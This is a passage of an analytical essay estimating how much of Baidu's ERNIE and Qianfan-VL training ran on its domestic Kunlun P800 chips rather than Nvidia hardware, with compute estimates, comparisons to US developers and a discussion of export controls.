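**Model FLOP utilization (MFU)** is the share of a cluster's theoretical peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own training computation. Scaling efficiency is the MFU of a large cluster divided by the MFU of a small one. If one type of chip reaches 20% MFU in a small cluster and another reaches 50%, then at 85% scaling efficiency they would reach 17% and 42.5% in a large one. The second large cluster would do two and a half times as much training per unit of peak speed as the first, despite having the same scaling efficiency.

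| Model | Hardware | Effective training time | Scaling efficiency | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qianfan-VL (September 2025) | More than 5,000 P800s | Not given | Over 90% | Not given |
| ERNIE 4.5, largest language model (2025) | 2,016 H800s | Not given | Not given | 47% |
| ERNIE 5.1, "important version" (May 2026) | Kunlun cluster | 97% | Over 85% for 10,000-card clusters | Not given |

The only MFU in the table is for Nvidia chips. The P800 figures show that Baidu can keep a large cluster running and add cards without losing much speed per card, but they don't show how fast each card runs.

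### Qianfan-VL: the best-documented P800 run

The multimodal model that Shen mentioned in November 2025 was probably Qianfan-VL, a family of models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters that read documents, charts and photographs. The Qianfan-VL paper, by Baidu's cloud division, is the most detailed account of any P800 training run.

The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models started from the finished weights of Meta's Llama 3.1, and the smallest model started from those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. The image-processing part came from InternViT, another existing model. Only the adapter, a small two-layer network that passes information from the image part to the language part, started with random values.

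The training after that was still substantial. According to *Qianfan-VL*, it had four stages:

1. The team trained only the adapter, on 100 billion tokens of images with captions and simple questions.
2. It then updated every parameter on 2.66 trillion tokens of general material, mostly text recognition and image captions.
3. A further 0.32 trillion tokens concentrated on documents, mathematics and other business uses.
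4. The last billion tokens taught the models to follow instructions.

The total is about 3 trillion tokens, roughly a fifth of the 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Updating all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model uses the same operations as pre-training it from scratch, so the run is evidence that P800s can do this kind of work. It is weaker evidence about stability, because training from random values can go wrong early on, and the team avoided most of that risk by starting with Llama, which was already trained.

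Qianfan-VL also puts less strain on the links between cards than a large ERNIE model, because Llama 3.1 sends every token through the whole network and tokens do not have to travel between experts. The team split each layer across the chips within a server, where links are fast, and gave successive groups of layers to different servers. Idle time between those groups stayed below 5%. The team also cut the time for large operations by 40% by overlapping one common type of exchange with the calculation that needed its results. The scaling efficiency of over 90% therefore comes from a workload that suits eight-card servers. The team does not give the size of the smaller cluster it used for comparison.

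### ERNIE 4.5: Nvidia for pre-training, Kunlun for fine-tuning

At the April 2025 conference where he announced the 30,000-card cluster, Li also presented a new model from the ERNIE 4.5 series. Baidu trained the largest language model in the series on the 2,016 H800s named in its technical report, so the two announcements do not show that the cluster trained the new model. The largest model has 300 billion parameters, 47 billion of them active for each token, and Baidu reached an MFU of 47% in training it.

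Baidu's published code matches the report. Its PaddlePaddle/ERNIE repository has one script that launches pre-training on 2,016 GPUs and another for 96. Baidu would have little reason to publish a script for such an odd number of chips unless its own engineers had used it. Both the report and the code come from Baidu, but they are specific and consistent with each other, so the training hardware is more certain for ERNIE 4.5 than for any other ERNIE model.

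If Baidu measured the 47% against the H800's 16-bit peak, as is usual, each H800 delivered about 465 TFLOP/s of useful work, more than the P800's theoretical maximum of 345 TFLOP/s.

Baidu supports fine-tuning ERNIE 4.5 on Kunlun chips, which adapts the finished model to a particular use and is a smaller job than training it from scratch. According to Baidu's quick-start guide, supervised fine-tuning, which here updates the whole model using example answers, needs at least 112 P800s. LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additional matrices, needs at least 16.

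Memory explains most of the difference between the 112 cards for full fine-tuning and the 16 for LoRA. Full fine-tuning typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, to hold the parameter, the direction in which to adjust it and a record of recent adjustments. A model with 300 billion parameters therefore needs 4.8 terabytes, not counting space for intermediate results. The 112 cards have 10.8 terabytes in total. LoRA needs the extra data only for its small matrices, so the 1.5 terabytes on 16 cards is enough.

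These are the smallest systems on which a customer can fine-tune the model, so they don't indicate the size of Baidu's own runs. The general documentation for the software, Baidu's *ERNIEKit*, mentions pre-training and lists FP8 arithmetic as one way to speed it up.

### ERNIE 5.0: no named chip

ERNIE 5.0 is a much larger model that processes text, images, video and audio. It has about a trillion parameters and activates less than 3% of them for each token. Baidu's ERNIE Team writes that it trained the model from scratch. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training system at length but does not name a chip.

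Several details suggest that the team used Nvidia chips. It built on the infrastructure of ERNIE 4.5, which ran on H800s. It managed memory with a feature of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moved data between servers with DeepEP, a library that DeepSeek wrote for Nvidia hardware. It also trained in FP8, a number format that the H800 supports in hardware, whereas Kunlunxin has published no FP8 speed for the P800.

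None of this is conclusive. The team refers to "GPU nodes", but Chinese companies and the trade press often call any accelerator a GPU, as Liang and Li did with the 10,000-card Kunlun cluster. According to Caixin Global, Baidu says Kunlun chips are compatible with Nvidia's software ecosystem, so code written for CUDA might run on them after some adaptation. The team also mentions storing intermediate results in FP8 to save memory, but a chip could do that without calculating in FP8.

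Baidu must have trained ERNIE 5.0 on a cluster of a different size from the 2,016 cards it used for ERNIE 4.5. The team split ERNIE 5.0's layers into 12 successive groups and spread the experts in each group over 64 cards. In the usual arrangement, the number of cards must then be a multiple of 12 × 64, or 768, and 2,016 is not. The most likely hardware is Nvidia chips, probably H800s, but Baidu has not confirmed it.

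### ERNIE 5.1: a smaller model taken from a larger one

The strongest claim for Kunlun concerns ERNIE 5.1. At Baidu's Create conference in May 2026, Shen said that an all-domestic Kunlun cluster had finished training an "important version" of the model, with 97% effective training time. Coinlive reported that he also gave a scaling efficiency of over 85% for 10,000-card clusters, though that figure may come from a different job. The strength of this evidence for Kunlun depends on how Baidu made ERNIE 5.1.

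Normally, a company that wants models of several sizes trains each one separately, or trains a large one and then compresses it. For ERNIE 5.0, Baidu used a method it calls elastic training, which prepares the large model to work with parts removed. During pre-training, the software varied three things at random:

- **Depth.** It used all the layers 75% of the time and skipped some of them in the remaining 25%.
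- **Width.** It let the router choose from all the experts 80% of the time and from a random subset otherwise.
- **Sparsity.** It sent each token to the standard number of experts 80% of the time and to fewer otherwise.

If the software made these choices independently, the full model was in use about 48% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8). The rest of the time, a smaller version did the same task using the shared parameters. This trained the layers and experts to be useful even when others were missing, so Baidu could later extract a smaller model that already worked. In the ERNIE Team's tests, a version with 35.8% of the total parameters and 53.7% of the active ones performed nearly as well as the full model.

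ERNIE 5.1 is one of these smaller models. According to The Decoder, Baidu had already done the heavy computation for ERNIE 5.0 when it chose what it considered the best combination of depth, width and sparsity for 5.1. i-SCOOP also describes 5.1 as derived from 5.0 rather than trained from scratch.

This is also the basis of Baidu's claim, reported in CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1* (2026), that pre-training ERNIE 5.1 cost only 6% as much as pre-training comparable models. The figure makes sense as the added cost of ERNIE 5.1 for a company that already has ERNIE 5.0. If a comparable model costs 100 million yuan to pre-train, Baidu would have spent another 6 million on 5.1. A competitor without a model like 5.0 would first have to pay for that larger model, so the 6% is a poor guide to the amount of computing behind ERNIE 5.1's abilities.

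By the same figure, even if P800s did all the pre-training specific to ERNIE 5.1, they did only about a seventeenth of the work of pre-training a comparable model from scratch. Shen's statement about Kunlun does not cover ERNIE 5.0, where most of the computation took place.

It is also possible that Baidu used the P800s mainly after pre-training, when it improves its models with reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model generates many answers, a checking system scores them, and training favours the better ones. The ERNIE Team found that generating the answers takes more than 90% of the time in this stage. This work is inference, which P800s already do for most of Baidu's services. An "important version" could mean the released model, an intermediate one or a variant for a particular use, and the phrase does not specify which stages the cluster handled.

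"All-domestic" is ambiguous too. TechInsights found P800s in both Samsung and Chinese packages, and the Chinese packages may contain imported dies. Shen may have meant that Chinese companies designed the chips and built the cluster.

If the announcement is accurate, it still goes beyond Qianfan-VL, because it concerns one of Baidu's main models and its scaling figure is for clusters about twice as large. An effective training time of 97% would mean that Baidu had largely solved frequent failures on Kunlun hardware. But the Qianfan-VL paper sets out the model's starting weights, data and training stages, while the evidence for ERNIE 5.1 is a short statement at a company event.

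### ERNIE 5.5: trained from scratch again

Baidu returned to training from scratch with its next model. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), published on November 5, describes a model with 280 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active, pre-trained on 33.5 trillion tokens. Baidu released the model as it stood after pre-training so that other developers could train it further. A week later, TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) reported the first version with further training. TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) reported that Baidu released that version's weights on November 24.

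The training software used FP8 and a new version of Baidu's own code for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026) describes both in detail but does not identify the chips. As with ERNIE 5.0, the use of FP8 fits Nvidia hardware better, and the same reservations apply. No earlier model supplied the starting weights, so the hardware behind ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base did all of its pre-training. If Baidu showed that this hardware was a P800 cluster, it would be the first documented case of Kunlun chips pre-training an ERNIE model from scratch.

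## How much ERNIE training the available chips allow

Four numbers determine how much computation a training run performs:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × MFU × seconds

Baidu's largest known P800 cluster has 30,000 cards, according to the company, and TechInsights gives the chip's rated speed. Nobody has published the MFU of a P800 cluster or the length of an ERNIE run on one, and Baidu has never said that it used all 30,000 cards to train a single model. The results below are therefore estimates of what the hardware could do.

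### What 30,000 P800s could do in 90 days

At 345 TFLOP/s each, 30,000 P800s have a combined peak of about 1.04 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which on paper equals some 10,500 H100s. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the cluster would perform 8.0 × 10²⁵ operations if it ran at its peak throughout. At an assumed MFU of 30 to 40%, it would do 2.4 to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of useful training. (10²⁵ is ten trillion trillion.)

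The table starts from the lower result and changes the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 30,000 cards, 345 TFLOP/s, 30% MFU, 90 days | 2.4 |
| 40% MFU | 3.2 |
| 20% MFU | 1.6 |
| 10,000 cards | 0.8 |
| 180 days | 4.8 |
| FP8 arithmetic at twice the speed | 4.8 |
| 10,000 cards and 20% MFU | 0.5 |
| FP8 at twice the speed and 40% MFU | 6.4 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of twelve. The FP8 rows are the least certain because Kunlunxin has not published an FP8 speed. Even if the P800 calculates twice as fast in FP8, the links between cards would not speed up, so the cards would be idle for more of the time.

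An MFU of 30 to 40% is probably generous. *MoE Parallel Folding* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia's engineers, using up to 1,024 H100s, reached 49.3% on Mixtral 8x22B, which has a few large experts, but only 39.0% on a version of Alibaba's Qwen2 with 64 small ones. ERNIE 5.0 also has many small experts. The Nvidia team dropped tokens when an expert received too many, which keeps the load even and makes a high MFU easier to reach. Baidu dropped none in training ERNIE 5.0. The 47% that Baidu reported for ERNIE 4.5 is also a poor guide to the P800, because Baidu used FP8 for part of that training on H800s, which are known to run faster in FP8.

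A larger cluster also tends to waste more of its computing capacity. According to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*, the team updated the model after each batch of up to 56 million tokens, or about 6,800 sequences of 8,192 tokens. It divided the layers into 12 groups and split each layer across four cards, so one pipeline took 48 cards. On 30,000 cards, about 625 pipelines would run side by side, and each would get only 11 sequences per update. Because each sequence has to pass through the 12 groups in turn, the cards would be idle about half the time on the simplest schedule, while the pipeline filled and emptied. On 2,016 cards, each pipeline would get about 160 sequences, and the idle share would fall to 6%. Baidu reduces this idle time by cutting the groups into smaller pieces. It could also use larger batches, but these eventually improve the model less per token.

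### Working backwards from the models

The calculation also runs in the other direction, from a model to the time it needs:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For every token, the model's prediction requires one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Calculating corrections to the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. The formula leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text.

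Baidu says ERNIE 5.0 has about 2.4 trillion parameters, of which less than 3% are active, so each token uses at most 72 billion. The technical report gives the amount of training data only as "trillions" of text tokens plus images, video and audio. Training on an assumed 30 trillion tokens would take up to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 48 days on 30,000 P800s at 30% MFU. Baidu later used a similar number, 33.5 trillion, for ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, but ERNIE 5.0's count could be well above or below 30 trillion. The run would take 24 days with 15 trillion tokens and 97 days with 60 trillion.

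The parameter count matters as much, and the technical report describes ERNIE 5.0 only as a trillion-parameter model. If it had exactly one trillion parameters, at most 30 billion would be active and the run would take 20 days.

Two other Baidu models need less guesswork, because Baidu has published both their size and their token counts.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Days on 30,000 P800s at 30% MFU |
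|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qianfan-VL, largest version | 70 billion | About 3 trillion | 1.3 | 5 |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | 14 billion | 33.5 trillion | 2.8 | 10 |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Up to 72 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 13 | 48 |

Qianfan-VL, the largest P800 run that Baidu has documented, used about a twentieth of the compute in the 90-day estimate. Training ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, the newest ERNIE model with published figures, would take 5,000 P800s about two months. Baidu has not said which chips it used for that model, but a P800 cluster of a size it has already run could have trained it.

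### Legal thresholds and other developers

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. At 30% MFU, the 30,000 cards would pass that threshold after 37 days. ERNIE 5.0 would also exceed it under the assumptions above, but not if it has only a trillion parameters or used much less data.

In December 2026 the American company Anthropic gave a rare indication of how much compute leading models need. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Anthropic clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that the company's largest models could still have used more,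 because the statement covers only "most" of them.

A 90-day run on Baidu's P800s would use between a quarter and a third of 10²⁶ FLOP. The cluster could therefore train a model with compute of the same order of magnitude as some of the best American models used, though the result would not necessarily be as capable. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for regulating large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

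The gap in total computing power is far wider. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five American developers were using in December 2025, converted into H100s:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Multiple of 30,000 P800s |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 166 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 151 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 113 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 95 |
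| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 59 |

At 40% MFU, Baidu's cluster would need 280 days to deliver 10²⁶ FLOP, while computing power on Anthropic's scale could in theory do it in two and a half days. Anthropic could not use all its chips for one run, because they are spread over many sites and many of them serve customers. But for each model it releases, it can run many more experiments and tolerate many more failed runs than Baidu can.

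The multiples in the table depend on whether chips are compared by their 8-bit or 16-bit speed. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed, or 16-bit speed for chips without 8-bit support (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). The 10,500 figure is based on 16-bit speed. It stays the same if the P800, like the H100, is twice as fast at 8 bits. If the P800 is no faster at 8 bits, the cluster counts as only about 5,200 H100s in Epoch AI's unit, and every multiple in the table doubles.

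ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This consists of about 460,000 bought legally from abroad, 452,000 smuggled in, 904,000 made by Chinese chipmakers and about a million that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has a higher median for smuggling, 660,000, and describes this as roughly a third of China's compute. That implies a total of around 2 million, close to ChinaTalk's figure without the rented chips. The 30,000 P800s are about 0.4% of ChinaTalk's total and 0.5% of the total implied by Epoch's figures.

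ChinaTalk also credits Kunlunxin with about 200,000 chips, equivalent to 25,800 H100s. That is 0.129 H100s per chip, exactly the ratio of the 8-bit speed of Kunlun 2, the previous generation, to that of the H100. ChinaTalk seems to have applied the older chip's speed to all of Kunlunxin's output, so its figure is probably too low if many of those chips are P800s.

Baidu's Nvidia chips may add more training capacity than the P800 cluster. By ChinaTalk's count, China bought about 116,000 H800s before the 2023 rule. Omdia's estimate of 30,000 H100-class chips for Baidu would be about a quarter of that supply. If those 30,000 chips were all H800s, they would have nearly three times the peak speed of 30,000 P800s.

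### What else needs the chips

AI companies use most of their hardware for work other than a single final training run. Before a long run, engineers test data mixtures and model designs in many smaller ones. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to such experiments and other research rather than final training runs. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between development and serving users. If Baidu did the same with its 30,000 cards and used half of the development share for experiments, 7,500 cards would be left for final runs. In 90 days at 30% MFU, they would deliver 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of what ERNIE 5.0 needs under the assumptions above.

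Reinforcement learning requires additional compute after pre-training and uses the chips less efficiently, because it is mostly inference. The model's answers also vary in length, so a few very long ones can hold up a batch while other chips wait. The ERNIE Team reduced the waste by having idle chips start on answers for later batches. It still trained on the questions in their original order, because training on whichever answers finished first would favour easy questions.

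Serving users and training models require the same cards, so more efficient serving software can free some of them for training. According to a promotional feature on Caixin's website, Baidu had an automated research system rewrite the code that runs ERNIE 5.5 Flash on P800s, and the best version generated text about 6.2 times as fast as the starting version. The test focused on quick responses, so the number of users each card can serve may have risen by much less. Still, a gain that large suggests that early P800 software used little of the hardware's capacity, and training code may have had similar room for improvement.

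Cloud customers compete with ERNIE training for Baidu's chips, and their demand is growing. Revenue from renting out AI accelerators grew 128% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to Baidu (2025), and 191% in the year after that, a more than sixfold increase over two years. 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026) reports growth of 43% over the latest quarter alone. Part of the increase may come from higher prices, and Baidu rents out both foreign and domestic chips, so the revenue does not show how many P800s are rented out. Contracts are also getting longer, so Baidu cannot easily take the chips back to train a larger ERNIE. The feature on Caixin's website reports that Baidu's three largest GPU customers all signed multi-year renewals in 2026, one of them for six times its previous term.

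Baidu's older hardware is also becoming less useful. In the third quarter of 2025 the company wrote down 16.2 billion yuan ($2.3 billion) of long-lived assets, according to Yicai's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss*. iTiger's *Baidu Reports Q3 Net Loss of 11.2 Billion Yuan* described them as outdated infrastructure and reported that, according to the finance chief, the charge would adapt Baidu's assets to high-end AI computing. The write-down means that Baidu expects to earn less from the equipment than its accounts had assumed, not that the machines have been switched off. Baidu did not say how much of the equipment was AI accelerators, so the charge doesn't show how much training capacity was lost, but replacing old equipment uses money that could otherwise buy more chips.

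Hardware failures take a smaller share. Baidu reports 97% effective training time for ERNIE 5.1, which implies a loss of 3%. If that run used 10,000 cards, a cluster of 30,000 would break down about three times as often and lose roughly 9%. This would lower the 90-day estimate from 2.4 to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Electricity is unlikely to limit a cluster of 30,000 P800s. If each chip draws about 400 watts, like an A100, the chips need 12 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips, so the whole site would need about 24 megawatts. By comparison, OpenAI had 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025. Electricity could be a limit for the million-card cluster that Baidu wants by 2030, which would need about 800 megawatts with chips like today's.

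### Do export controls hold Baidu back?

In 2023, Robin Li warned that the restrictions would slow Chinese AI in the long run. Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei, China's largest AI chipmaker, supports this view. Epoch AI finds that the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output, and expects the company to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With Chinese memory alone, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028. Kunlunxin is much smaller than Huawei and needs the same kind of memory for the P800.

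Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, argued the opposite. In Taipei in May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said they had given Chinese chipmakers energy and government support. On this view, the controls mainly gave those companies a market that Nvidia would otherwise have supplied. Huang had a commercial interest in ending the restrictions, but Kunlunxin's recent history fits his argument. The company has won large outside customers and is seeking a valuation many times that of its last funding round.

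The compute estimates weaken the simplest version of Li's argument, because they suggest Baidu has enough domestic chips to train another model of ERNIE 5.0's likely size in a few months if it dedicates them to the task. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, says it trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Chinese chips, according to Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), which adds that such statements reveal little without numbers.

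Money is another explanation for Baidu's modest scale. Caixin's *Baidu Posts Record Revenue Decline as Ad Business Falters* (2025) reported that advertising revenue had fallen 18% in a year and that the resulting loss cast doubt on the company's investments in AI and chips. Baidu's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 30.8 billion yuan, a rate of about $17 billion a year. OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion on computing in 2026, which Baidu could not have matched even if it could have bought any chip.

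But Baidu's budget does not explain why it relies on chips with a third of the H800's speed. Matching 10,500 H100s takes almost three times as many P800s, which require more servers and network equipment and lead to more frequent failures. The controls also make supply hard to expand, because Kunlunxin cannot freely buy foreign memory or have a restricted chip made at a foreign foundry. These constraints therefore limit any single run less than they limit how many runs and experiments Baidu can do while also serving its users and cloud customers.

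Huang's argument has two weaknesses in Baidu's case. Baidu had two generations of Kunlun in production before the first restrictions, so the controls did not create the programme. Much of the protection also comes from Beijing, which withheld approval for H200 purchases after Washington had allowed the sales, American Bazaar reported. Kunlunxin might therefore keep much of its protected market even if Washington lifted its controls.

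A protected market also helps Kunlunxin more than ERNIE, because as long as dies and memory are scarce, orders from outside Baidu raise Kunlunxin's value without adding to ERNIE's training capacity.

Baidu's purchases are evidence for Li's side of the argument. In 2023, when it could still legally buy the A800 and H800, it placed large orders with Nvidia, as did other Chinese companies, even though it already had Kunlun 2. The P800 came later, and Baidu has not been free to choose between it and Nvidia's fastest chips.
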